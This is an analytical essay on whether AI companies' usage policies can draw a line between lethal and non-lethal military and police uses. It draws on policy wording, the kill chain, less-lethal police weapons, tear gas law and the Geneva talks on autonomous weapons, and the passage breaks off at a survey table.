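# Can AI usage policies separate lethal from non-lethal uses?

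## What AI usage policies forbid and what "lethal" can mean

Companies that sell access to large AI models publish acceptable use policies, also called usage policies, which are usually part of the contract or licence. The policies list forbidden uses, from fraud and child abuse to election interference, and several companies also restrict weapons and military work. But armed forces and police are customers too, and much of what they want from a language model, such as translation or help with paperwork, hurts nobody.

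A company that wants their business but no part in killing may try to draw a lethality line, a rule that forbids only uses that kill. Whether such a rule can work depends partly on its wording and on how the company enforces it. It probably depends more on what "lethal" means, since people use the word in at least three senses, and the same software can be lethal in one sense but not in another.

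### Whom the rules bind, and how a supplier enforces them

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to the company's products. That includes people who use its app, developers who build on its Claude models, customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, and end users of other companies' products that include Claude. Other suppliers use contracts to pass on the duty to comply. Meta's developer terms, as recorded in August 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in such documents, require a business to make its end users comply and hold it responsible if they do not. Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct for cloud customers also covers models that other companies supply through its cloud, so a customer who uses Claude through a cloud provider can be subject to two sets of rules.

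A supplier can enforce its usage policy through contracts, technical controls and withdrawal of service. If a customer breaks the rules in a contract and the supplier finds out, the supplier has grounds to sue or end the deal. A contract can also loosen the rules. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate.

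Technical control means building the limits into the service, through filters that block a request, monitoring that flags it, or training that makes the model refuse. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), from CRFM, a Stanford research centre on large general-purpose models, reports that many developers say they use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make policy violations less likely. In this method, people's ratings shape the model's answers. The paper's example is Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, where the risks that Meta trained against corresponded closely to the policy in the licence. However, Meta's list covered crime, hateful or harmful activity and unqualified advice, but not military use, which the licence also banned. A policy can therefore ban a use that the model has not been trained to refuse.

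Anthropic may enforce its policy by warning a user, or by slowing, limiting, suspending or closing the account. Governments tend to get gentler treatment. In a letter to Amnesty International dated 12 May, OpenAI (2026) described its agreement with the Pentagon as a combination of contract restrictions, guardrails that refuse or redirect prohibited requests, and embedded staff who look out for emerging risks. If OpenAI finds a violation, it promises to "work with the Department to remediate", which falls well short of cutting off service. However, its later principles for such work allow it to narrow, suspend or end a partnership after "sustained or systemic misalignment".

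All three means are weaker when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can then run it without the developer's involvement. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, checked the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public repository, and found an acceptable use policy for only 106 of them. They add that US courts have generally doubted whether terms shown only as a link are enforceable, and that these developers often have no practical way to see how people use their models.

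### The wording at six companies

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Anthropic's policy both took effect in November 2026, Anthropic's on the 12th according to ConductAtlas. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI and last revised them in August (SpaceXSI, 2026). Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* covers models that anyone can download, and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats its military ban. Meta's newer Muse models have a separate policy.

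| Company and date | Wording on weapons and military use | What the rule turns on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, effective 20 November 2026 | No "weapons development, procurement, or use", conventional weapons included. No national security, police or intelligence work without OpenAI's approval. No high-stakes automation in those fields without human review | Weapons, autonomy, customer |
| Anthropic, effective 12 November 2026 | No designing, making or testing of weapons. No software for operating them, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement". No arming of drones | Weapons, customer |
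| Google, last modified 17 December 2024 | No content that facilitates violence or terrorism. Nothing on weapons or armed forces | Violence |
| Meta, Llama 3, undated | No activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm", among them "military, warfare", espionage, guns and illegal weapons | Risk of death or injury, field of use |
| Microsoft, version 2.0, 1 April 2025 | No use "in any manner that can inflict harm". Human oversight where a decision may cause physical harm. Nothing on weapons or armed forces | Harm, autonomy |
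| SpaceXSI, effective 14 August 2026 | No "critically harming human life". No biological or chemical weapons or weapons of mass destruction. Nothing on conventional weapons or armed forces | Killing, type of weapon |

None of the six policies draws the line at lethality alone. SpaceXSI's comes closest, but it also bans destroying property, which, read literally, would rule out almost any combat use. Microsoft's ban on uses that can inflict harm is wider still, yet Microsoft has supplied the Pentagon for decades. Presumably neither company means its rule to cover a soldier acting on lawful orders, but customers cannot tell that from the text. Google's policy is unclear in the same way. Google promised in 2018 not to design AI for weapons, but that promise was in its AI Principles, which governed Google's conduct, not its customers'.

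Meta's policy forbids activities that carry a risk of death or injury, "including" use related to the military. It is unclear whether this treats every military use as dangerous, even payroll, or covers only the dangerous ones. The ambiguity has little effect on the largest military customer, because Meta has exempted US national security agencies and their contractors since 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic both name weapons directly in their public usage policies, and each has further terms elsewhere. OpenAI banned military use outright until January 2024, but now lets approved partners do things its general policy forbids. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) introduced principles on 8 July that set the limits for those partners. The principles do not prohibit targeting as such. OpenAI declines to separate offensive from defensive operations because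 the same operation can count as either, depending on its purpose and context. It rules out the use of force without "appropriate human judgment", which means people need not decide on every action but must decide beforehand what type of target the system may engage, for how long, over what area and under which constraints. OpenAI's rules for approved armed forces therefore mainly restrict autonomy, rather than weapons as its public policy does.

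Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, attributed the phrase to the customer, the Pentagon, in remarks that appeared in Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026).

Anthropic's equivalent is the tailored government contract. Its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 was about two limits it wanted to keep in its contract, on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons. Readers therefore cannot tell from either company's public page what an army may do with its model.

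Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years, argues in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that companies deliberately use vague wording to keep their leaders' options open. The wording may also be vague because nobody can foresee every use. But OpenAI's policy is more detailed on other subjects, with nine lines on protecting minors and only one on weapons. Anthropic's policy fits her description less well because it has six separate entries on weapons, though a government contract can replace them.

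### Three readings of "lethal"

A program might label each vehicle in drone video as a truck, car or bus. A relief agency might use it to count trucks on a flooded road. An army might give the labels to the officers who choose targets, on a day when nobody fires. The next day, the army might do the same, strike one of the trucks and kill the driver. Is the program lethal?

An AI system can be considered lethal by effect if its use results in someone's death, by design if its maker built it to kill, or by function if it does a step in the kill chain. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result.

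| Use of the same program | By effect | By design | By function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief agency counts trucks | No | No | No |
| Army chooses targets from the labels, nobody fires | No | No | Yes |
| Army strikes a truck, the driver dies | Yes | No | Yes |

Defining "lethal" by effect comes closest to what most people care about, but it is awkward to use as a rule. The supplier learns whether a use was lethal only after the strike, if at all, and the outcome depends on what an officer did with the label. A company can base its rule on risk instead, as Meta does, but risk is a broad category. Meta's list of dangerous activities also includes transport technology and heavy machinery.

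Judging "lethal" by what a system was designed to do lets a provider classify the system before selling it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) took this approach when it ruled out systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life", and the current version still refers to systems "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force". But most AI is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. Nobody designed a general-purpose language model to kill, so by this test the model always counts as non-lethal, and only what a customer builds with it can count as lethal. The vehicle labeller also counts as non-lethal, even when the driver is killed.

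Under the reading by function, the labeller counts as lethal as soon as the army connects it to targeting. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, took a similar view when OpenAI dropped its military ban. In IBTimes UK's *Why Is Tech Giant OpenAI Weakening Firm's Stance Against Business With Militaries?* she called it disingenuous to contribute to warfighting platforms while claiming no part in weapons. Shoker raises the underlying question of whether anyone can judge a model in isolation from the weapon system around it.

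The objection to a function test is that it has no obvious stopping point. Weather forecasts and road maps also help an aircrew reach a target, and a company that counted every contribution could sell almost nothing to an air force. OpenAI treats this as a matter of degree. When it reviews a targeting system, it considers the system's role in the process, how close it is to the use of force, and whether people can effectively manage it. OpenAI says these judgments will accumulate like common law, but it has promised to share the precedents only within the company.

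The six policies would treat the labeller differently. Meta's wording forbids the army's version, whether or not there is a strike, unless the army has an exemption. The third day is the only one on which SpaceXSI's rule about human life clearly applies. Under OpenAI's general policy, the army would need approval in any case, and the rest depends on whether labelling a truck counts as "use" of a weapon. Anthropic's public rules probably forbid it for two reasons. They cover software for targeting, and they prohibit tracking people or their property without consent, a ban that expressly includes "battlefield management".

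### The kill chain, step by step

US military doctrine divides a strike on a target that may move or vanish into six steps.

1. Find. An analyst or a sensor picks out something that may be a target. AI can scan far more video than people have time to watch, and the labeller does most of its work here.
2. Fix. Analysts establish what the thing is and exactly where it is. Software matches the video frame to maps or satellite images to get coordinates, and checks the label against other evidence such as radar or intercepted radio traffic.
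3. Track. The crew keeps the target in view while it moves. Software follows the same truck from frame to frame, picks it up again after a bridge or a line of trees, and hands it over to another camera.
4. Target. Commanders decide whether to attack and with what, and weigh the law, their orders and the likely harm to civilians. Here armed forces use decision-support systems, software that sorts information or proposes actions for a person to approve. Such a system may rank targets, suggest a weapon or estimate the damage. A language model can summarise the intelligence file or draft the strike request.
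5. Engage. The crew fires. AI may steer the weapon in its last seconds. If a weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, it is an autonomous weapon system.
6. Assess. Analysts check what the strike did. Software compares images from before and after, and its result may send the crew back for a second strike.

Force is used only at the "engage" step, and AI does most of its work earlier. Shoker writes of autonomous weapons that "the least AIish component of the AI weapons system is the trigger." A rule that covers only who or what fires will therefore miss most of what a model contributes.

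The policies also cover the steps unevenly. Anthropic names targeting and engagement, and its surveillance rules cover tracking. OpenAI's principles call for "heightened scrutiny" of systems that automate substantial parts of targeting. They mention identifying targets only in a ban on systems that also select and engage them autonomously, without appropriate human authorization, so the ban doesn't cover a program that finds targets for an officer to review. Neither company names strike assessment, though an assessment can lead to another strike. Finding targets and assessing strikes are also the steps that look most like ordinary image analysis, and a supplier could truthfully describe them as non-lethal.

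### How a non-lethal category can fail

A product or a use that starts on the permitted side of a lethality line can end up in a killing in three ways.

- Repurposing: a user puts the product to a use for which its maker did not design or sell it.
- Integration into a kill chain: the product goes on doing what its maker sold it to do, and its output becomes an input to a strike.
- Reclassification: someone changes the words or the category that decide whether the rule forbids a use, while the use itself stays the same.

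## Less-lethal weapons in policing

Police forces and armies separated lethal tools from non-lethal ones long before AI companies tried to. They buy rubber bullets, tear gas and Tasers to stop or disperse people at a low risk of killing them. A Taser fires darts on wires and locks a person's muscles with electric current. The decades-long record of these weapons is a good test of whether a category based on a product's design remains accurate once thousands of officers are using the product.

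The US Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (Directive 3000.03E, 2013) defines non-lethal weapons as those "explicitly designed and primarily employed to incapacitate" people or equipment immediately, while minimizing deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage. The definition depends on a weapon's intended effect and usual use, not its actual results. The directive adds that these weapons do not eliminate the risk of death and are not meant to. The version it replaced (Department of Defense, 1996) stated more bluntly that non-lethal weapons "shall not be required to have a zero probability" of killing or permanently injuring anyone.

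The directive also lets commanders use non-lethal weapons to make lethal ones more effective. If a dazzling light drives a gunman out of cover and a rifleman then shoots him, the light is still a non-lethal weapon under the definition, even though it contributed to his death.

The term "non-lethal" describes the aim of these weapons, but it sounds like a guarantee that they won't kill. They sometimes do, which is the main reason to prefer "less-lethal", the usual term in policing. The US Park Police use "less-lethal" in the National Park Service's *Documenting Use of Force Incidents* (2026), which gives "less-than-lethal" and "intermediate force" as other common names. The Pentagon still uses "non-lethal" in its directive, but it now calls the responsible office the Joint Intermediate Force Capabilities Office.

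US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) agents may carry rubber bullets and pepper balls, but a department rule counts a shot with an impact weapon at someone's head or neck as deadly force. Reason (2026) describes the rule in an article about a protester whom federal agents blinded in one eye with a "nonlethal" round. Classifying each shot seems more accurate to me than labeling the weapon, but a manufacturer cannot do that at the time of sale.

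### Deaths and lasting injuries

Haar et al. (2017) searched the literature from 1990 to mid-2017 for injuries from kinetic impact projectiles, which include rubber and plastic bullets and bean bag rounds. They found 26 usable studies covering 1,984 injured people, of whom 53 died and 300 were permanently disabled. Strikes to the head and neck accounted for about half of the deaths and more than four-fifths of the disabilities. Of 310 eye injuries, 261 caused permanent blindness.

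These figures do not give the odds of dying after a hit, because the studies relied largely on people who reached a doctor and so missed many who went home with a bruise. One series included only people who had died. It supplied 17 of the 53 deaths, and excluding it lowers the share of deaths from 2.7% to 1.8%. Eleven of the 26 studies came from Israel and the Palestinian territories and mostly covered bullets containing metal, which are probably deadlier than plain rubber or plastic ones.

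The review explains why the weapons kill. Their projectiles leave the barrel about as fast as live ammunition, so they are dangerous at close range. At longer range, they are too inaccurate for an officer to be sure of hitting a leg. Manufacturers recommend safe distances, but these vary widely and nobody has validated them well.

The main evidence on Tasers comes from three US counts. Reuters searched court records, police reports and news stories for deaths after Taser use (method note in Carrier Management, 2017). The Associated Press (AP) counted deaths after police used any force other than gunfire (Dunklin, Foley and colleagues, 2024, *Why Did More Than 1,000 People Die After Police Subdued Them*). *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* (Petersen, Koper and colleagues, 2024) started from a sample of uses instead of a list of deaths.

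| Count | What it covers | Deaths | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, in Carrier Management | Police Taser use, 1983 to July 2017 | 1,005 | Taser a cause or contributing factor in 153 of 712 official rulings |
| AP, in Dunklin and colleagues | Police force without guns, 2012 to 2021 | 1,036 | Police caused or contributed to about half, according to medical officials |
| Petersen and colleagues | 2,348 uses of less-lethal weapons at 17 agencies, 2015 to 2019 | 3 | Two after Tasers, one after a police dog |

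Tasers do not necessarily cause the deaths that follow their use. Officers often used other force as well, and many of the people who died had taken drugs or had heart trouble, so some might have died anyway. But official rulings probably miss cases. Dunklin and colleagues describe Taylor Ware, a former Marine in a manic episode, who died after dog bites, Taser shocks, face-down restraint and a sedative. The coroner ruled that he died naturally of "excited delirium", a diagnosis that major medical groups oppose. Two experts who reviewed the case for the AP said the police contributed to his death.

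Neither list of deaths includes the number of uses, so neither gives a risk per use. The AP's list is also incomplete because some states restrict access to records. Stevens, Pritchard and Wieffering (2024) note in *This Is How Reporters Documented 1,000 Deaths After Police Force* that they could document one death in Philadelphia, a city of 1.6 million, and one in Philadelphia, Mississippi, population 7,000. Petersen's sample does include the number of uses, and it suggests about one death in 800 uses. But three deaths are too few for a reliable rate, and only 26 of the 99 agencies the researchers approached took part.

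The number of deaths caused by Tasers is still disputed after three decades, which is discouraging for any usage policy that defines "lethal" by effect. The manufacturer accepted responsibility for only 24 deaths in the period Reuters studied, all from falls, fires and other secondary injuries, while medical examiners had named the Taser in 153. A supplier is therefore unlikely to learn quickly whether its product has killed someone.

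Misuse accounts for part of the toll. The manufacturer, now called Axon, warns against repeated or prolonged shocks, much as an AI company lists forbidden uses. *In Hundreds of Deadly Police Encounters, Officers Broke Multiple Safety Guidelines* (Seewer, Dunklin and Stevens, 2024) reports that 538 of the 1,036 deaths in the AP's count involved Tasers, and that in at least 180 of those the officers fired more than three times or for more than 15 seconds in total. In South Boston, Virginia, three officers shocked a man 20 times in total, continuing after they had handcuffed him. One of them testified that an officer who obeyed all of Axon's warnings "would not tase anyone".

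In the most recent US data, Physicians for Human Rights and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, verified 412 incidents between June 2025 and May 2026 in which officers misused crowd-control weapons at protests against immigration enforcement. People had visible or self-reported injuries in 119 of them, including head injuries and blindness. The researchers worked mainly from video and photographs, which don't show hearing loss or the effects of inhaled gas. They looked only for misuse, so the figures don't show how often officers used the weapons properly.

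### Whether they replace gunfire

Defenders reply that such counts leave out people whom police would otherwise have shot. I think this is a serious objection, because someone who survives a Taser instead of dying from a bullet never appears in them. Bleetman, Hepper and Sheridan (2022), in *The use of TASER devices in UK policing*, explain that British police adopted the Taser in 2003 to fill the gap between irritant sprays and firearms, and they judge it relatively safe when officers use it lawfully. In some of the AP's cases, police clearly used a Taser in place of a gun. In Cohasset, Massachusetts, in 2018, officers used Tasers on a man who was stabbing a woman. He died and she survived, and the prosecutor concluded that the officers would have been justified in shooting him.

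But the argument only covers encounters where the officer would otherwise have fired a gun, and those are probably a minority. In Petersen's sample, 18% of the people had a weapon. In the AP's count, police were facing or stopping a danger in about 30% of the deaths, and in roughly 25% the person was harming nobody or had committed at most a minor offence. In many encounters where the officer would not have fired a gun, the realistic alternative was to use hands or a baton, or to be more patient.

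A Taser may still be an improvement on a baton. Petersen and colleagues report that earlier research generally found that Tasers and chemical sprays reduce injury and death compared with traditional force. Their own study compares less-lethal weapons only with one another, so it can't show how they compare with guns.

National totals don't help much either, because nobody knows how many people police would kill without less-lethal weapons. Over 90% of agencies have these weapons, and Mapping Police Violence's *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026) still counts at least 1,314 people killed by US police that year, 5% fewer than in 2024 and the first fall in six years. Less-lethal weapons also can't always replace guns. APM Reports (2019) found Tasers less reliable than the manufacturer had claimed, which matters a great deal when an officer faces someone with a gun.

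### The Dallas robot and the San Francisco vote

Rubber bullets and Tasers are at least weapons. Police in Dallas killed a man with a machine for making bombs safe.

On 7 July 2016 Micah Xavier Johnson shot dead five police officers and barricaded himself in a building. *Dallas police used a robot to kill a gunman* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) reports that he talked with negotiators for hours before he began firing again. Officers then attached an explosive charge of about a pound to the arm of a Remotec F-5, a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it up to him and detonated the charge, killing him. Police chief David Brown said other options would have put officers in grave danger. *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (James, 2016), a note for the US Congress, treats the killing as the first of its kind.

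Police had repurposed robots for milder uses before one killed the Dallas shooter. Live Science's *'Bomb Robot' Kills Dallas Shooter* reports that police in Ohio used a robot in 2014 to spray a robbery suspect with tear gas, and that police in San Jose used one in 2015 to carry a phone and a pizza to a man threatening suicide. The same arm can carry a pizza or a bomb, so it's hard to see what technical limit the manufacturer could have built in. A contract could have banned the use, but the officers would have had to decide during a gunfight whether to honour the ban.

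It is also unclear whether a supplier should want such a ban. The police could presumably have shot Johnson lawfully given a clear shot, so a ban on using the robot to kill would have made killing him more dangerous for the officers but no less legal. The Dallas Observer's *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas* (2023) found little sign that armed police robots had spread since the case.

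On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8–3 to let police use robots armed with explosives in extreme situations where lives were at stake (Lauer, 2022). Only certain officers could have deployed them, and only after trying everything else. The vote drew protests, and a week later the supervisors unanimously banned the practice. They also sent the question back to a committee and could still allow limited cases, according to OPB's *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022).

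The robots stayed the same, but their classification changed and then changed back within eight days. If a supplier's policy had deferred to local rules, its limit on killing would have changed twice in that time without the supplier doing anything. More encouragingly, an elected body could debate the use in public before anyone needed it, which a supplier can rarely do.

### Axon's Taser drone

Axon proposed an armed drone that would fall outside a ban on lethal uses because its weapon was a Taser. On 2 June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced that it would develop drones carrying Tasers to stop mass shootings. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, called them "non-lethal drones", as Barrett (2022) reported in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*.

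A few weeks earlier, Axon's AI ethics board of outside experts had considered a much smaller plan, a pilot in which police would have used the drone only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. The board still voted 8–4 against it, while drafting controls in case Axon went ahead. The plan Axon announced would have put drones in schools and public places in advance, alongside AI-powered surveillance cameras.

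Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they objected to constant surveillance, which they expected to fall hardest on communities that police already watch closely, and saw no realistic chance that the drone would stop mass shootings. They also complained that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. Calling the drone non-lethal addressed none of these objections. Within weeks, before the product existed, the plan had also grown from replacing an officer's gun to stationing drones in schools.

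Axon halted the Taser drone project that day, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The board was only advisory, though it had earlier helped keep facial recognition out of Axon's products. Axon later bought a military drone maker, as Reilly reported in *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. A 2025 study, *Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure*, tested the newer Taser 10 on volunteers and mentioned drones as a way to use the weapon over greater distances.

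The AI policies of 2026 would probably treat such a drone differently. OpenAI's general policy would require special permission for it, however safe it was, while SpaceXSI's rule on human life would presumably allow it, at least as long as no one died.

### Tear gas: allowed for police, banned in war

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention regulates tear gas by purpose rather than by lethality. It permits "riot control agents" such as CS, a common tear gas, for law enforcement, in types and quantities that suit that purpose. It prohibits their use "as a method of warfare".

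This looks backwards if the aim is to protect the more vulnerable target. The usual explanation is that soldiers under a gas attack can't tell tear gas from nerve gas and may retaliate with something worse. Gas can also drive people out of shelter and into gunfire, which helps kill them even if the gas poisons nobody.

Russia's war in Ukraine has tested the rule. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, sent experts three times at Ukraine's request. In February 2025, the OPCW (2025) confirmed for the second time that samples from the front line in the Dnipropetrovsk region contained CS. Its third report, in June, found CS in all three incidents it investigated. Crowley and Dando (2025) note in *Development and use of riot control agents* that the evidence included grenades dropped by drones on Ukrainian positions. Ukraine blames Russia, which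 denies it and accuses Ukraine of the same thing. The OPCW's reports did not identify who was responsible. According to the Odessa Journal, Ukraine's military counted 224 uses of hazardous chemicals by Russian forces in January 2026, but that count comes from one side in the war.

A rule based on setting makes violations easier to establish. The investigators needed to show only that the substance was CS and that someone had used it on a battlefield, not that it had killed anyone or that anyone had intended it to. The use has continued despite the clear rule and the laboratory evidence.

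The boundary is also less clear away from a front line. According to War on the Rocks, the US military worried in the 1990s about fighters mixing with civilians, and President Clinton promised the Senate faster work on non-lethal alternatives to tear gas to help win ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Part of the Pentagon's non-lethal weapons programme thus grew out of the treaty's limits.

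The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas, which can kill if they use too much of it in a closed space. Some governments also argued that the treaty's law enforcement exception let them use chemicals that act on the central nervous system, including pharmaceutical drugs. In 2021, the treaty's members decided that spraying these as aerosols was inconsistent with law enforcement. Crowley and Dando consider such chemicals a growing threat and also warn about delivery equipment for tear gas, such as large sprayers, multi-barrel launchers and drones. The OPCW's scientific advisers warned in 2023 that such systems increasingly resemble military equipment and that users could refill them with other chemicals, including chemical warfare agents.

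## The word "lethal" in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The chemical weapons treaty regulates tear gas according to where someone uses it, so nobody has to decide whether the gas is lethal. In 2013, however, governments that want rules for autonomous weapons put "lethal" in the name of the weapons they planned to discuss, and twelve years later they were still arguing about what the name covers.

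The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks from the 2013 mandate to the Group of Governmental Experts, which the parties set up in 2016. The group works by consensus, so one country can block a text. Like the wording of a usage policy, its definition of lethal autonomous weapons matters because any rules that governments later agree on would not cover a weapon outside it.

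### How the definition changed

In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) names the definition of these weapons as one of the main disagreements, along with human control. At the group's September 2025 session, delegations discussed a revised opening section from the Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, on the Thursday. By Friday, they were discussing new wording from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), as Varella (2025) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

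The draft that followed, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), kept "lethal" in the label but left death out of the main definition. That definition covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A clause underneath adds that a system still counts if it can be used without loss of life, for instance to destroy objects or injure people. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, reports that the Chair's team had deleted a passage defining "lethal" and replaced "death" with "loss of life". The main sentence of a later version by the Chair, which Sari (2026) quotes, does not make death a criterion either.

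The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) quotes the report's definition, which covers weapons that can pick out and attack a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without a human operator having to intervene.

Before the group adopted the text, the Chair ruled out reading it as covering only weapons built to kill, rather than any weapon that might kill. In a United Nations transcript of the session, he said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, including the manner of engagement, and that neither a system's purpose nor its primary function matters. He said the group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them. A purpose test would presumably have let a government exclude a weapon by declaring that it was for use against equipment.

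The Geneva text defines lethality by capability, which differs from the three readings set out earlier (effect, design and function). This test can be applied before anyone has died, unlike a test of effect, and it doesn't depend on the manufacturer's description of its product, as a test of design would. But "lethal" then excludes very few weapons that use physical force. Tasers and rubber bullets have killed people, so an armed drone that picked its own targets and fired a Taser at them would seem to qualify as lethal.

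Most of the narrowing comes from who chooses the target. The Chair distinguished attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out have picked a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, from attacks in which they give the system a category and let it select which members to hit. Only the second kind clearly stays within the definition. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* describes one such weapon, the Israeli Harpy. Its crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any target is. It circles, scans for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems and dives on a match.

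Software that proposes targets to an officer falls outside the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system, even if it influences every strike in a campaign, because a person then decides whether to fire.

### What the review conference decided

The report went to the treaty's review conference in November 2026 and recommended that the parties consider and endorse its contents and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The two camps had already disagreed at a preparatory meeting in September, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty and complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Russia saw no convincing argument for any new restriction or prohibition.

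The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. She blames Russia for blocking formal negotiations, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both Russia and the United States. The parties agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting.

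The September definition is not binding. The Chair called it a working characterisation, and Türkiye stated for the record that it does not prejudge any future understanding.

### Whether a system can be lethal at all

Lundgren and Wood, two philosophers who work on military technology, argue in their November 2026 draft that the word is misplaced because lethality is generally a property of a use rather than a system. A household hammer can be lethal or non-lethal depending on how someone uses it, and its maker could do little in the design to rule out lethal use. Even high explosive may kill nobody if an army directs it only at unoccupied equipment.

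Defining autonomous weapons by their use instead produces odd results, as they show in their criticism of a rival definition based on the purpose of a deployment. Under such a rule, a missile-armed autonomous drone would stop being an autonomous weapon system whenever its commander sent it out only to take pictures, and would become one again if the commander switched it to attack in mid-flight. Rules on testing or buying weapons would be hard to apply to something whose category could change during a flight.

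Their solution is to leave lethality out of the basic definition. They define an autonomous weapon system as a machine-based weapon system that, if it works properly, can identify, select and engage targets after activation without human input at the time. Anyone who needs a narrower category can add terms, such as the kind of target or the degree of autonomy. "Lethal" is one of these optional terms. They would apply it to systems "designed to be lethal" and call the others "less-lethal".

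They object that the 2026 wording is too broad. Many systems that target only equipment can cause loss of life, for example when debris from an intercepted missile falls on a town. On the Chair's reading, a purely defensive interceptor could therefore count as a lethal autonomous weapon system.

The argument about use seems right as far as it goes, but it makes a lethality line hard to apply in a usage policy. If lethality depends on use, a supplier cannot sort its products into lethal and non-lethal ones when it sells them. It has to sort uses, which means finding out about them. The bomb-disposal robot in Dallas is a better example than a hammer because it was built to save lives.

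This argument has two weaknesses. Design affects how likely an object is to kill, so a regulator may reasonably treat a rifle differently from a hammer even though both can kill. Lundgren and Wood accept this when they bring back "designed to be lethal", but that is close to the test that the Geneva group refused, and it allows the same relabelling. They also suggest that one might conclusively rule out lethality for systems that operate purely by electronic, cyber or information means. That exception is doubtful if, as they say, jamming creates real risks for people when navigation fails.

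The Red Cross also leaves "lethal" out of its definition. Its position paper (ICRC, 2026) defines autonomous weapon systems only by their ability to select and engage targets unaided. The ICRC worries that the user cannot know in advance exactly who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where, and this applies to a weapon that destroys trucks as much as to one that kills soldiers.

The ICRC has not made the word a sticking point, however. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) uses the abbreviation "LAWS", with the L for "lethal", in its proposed provisions. In the paper, the ICRC also endorses the definition in the July draft and urges governments not to weaken it, but it presses hardest for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

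### The case for keeping the word

People first worried about autonomous weapons because they could kill. A truck destroyed by mistake can be replaced, unlike a driver killed by mistake. Much of the ethical literature holds that a decision to kill requires human judgment and a person who is accountable for it, but few writers say the same about disabling a radio mast. A definition that dropped "lethal" would group weapons that kill people with weapons that only disable equipment.

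The word "lethal" may also help governments agree. Lundgren and Wood object that the usual definition, which omits "lethal", already covers landmines and missile interceptors, and could even cover a propaganda chatbot that selects people online and "engages" them with messages. Requiring lethality would exclude the chatbot and keep the talks within the mandate that governments have accepted since 2013. Any of the 128 parties can block a text, so a narrower subject should have a better chance of agreement.

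The November conference is some evidence against this second argument. By then the definition already included a test of death and everyone had accepted the report, but the negotiations still did not start. Russia said it objected to new rules of any kind, and a tighter definition would not have resolved that objection.

The claim that "lethal" matches public feeling is easier to check. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey about military AI that the polling company Ipsos ran in January 2026. It had 1,000 respondents in each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Respondents rated six uses, chosen to vary in lethality and in how much control people keep, on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate".

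| | AI supports a decision | A person stays in the loop | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommend safe evacuation routes during combat | Steer drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identify possible targets for future air strikes | Suggest ways to attack during combat | Detect and destroy enemy units on the battlefield |

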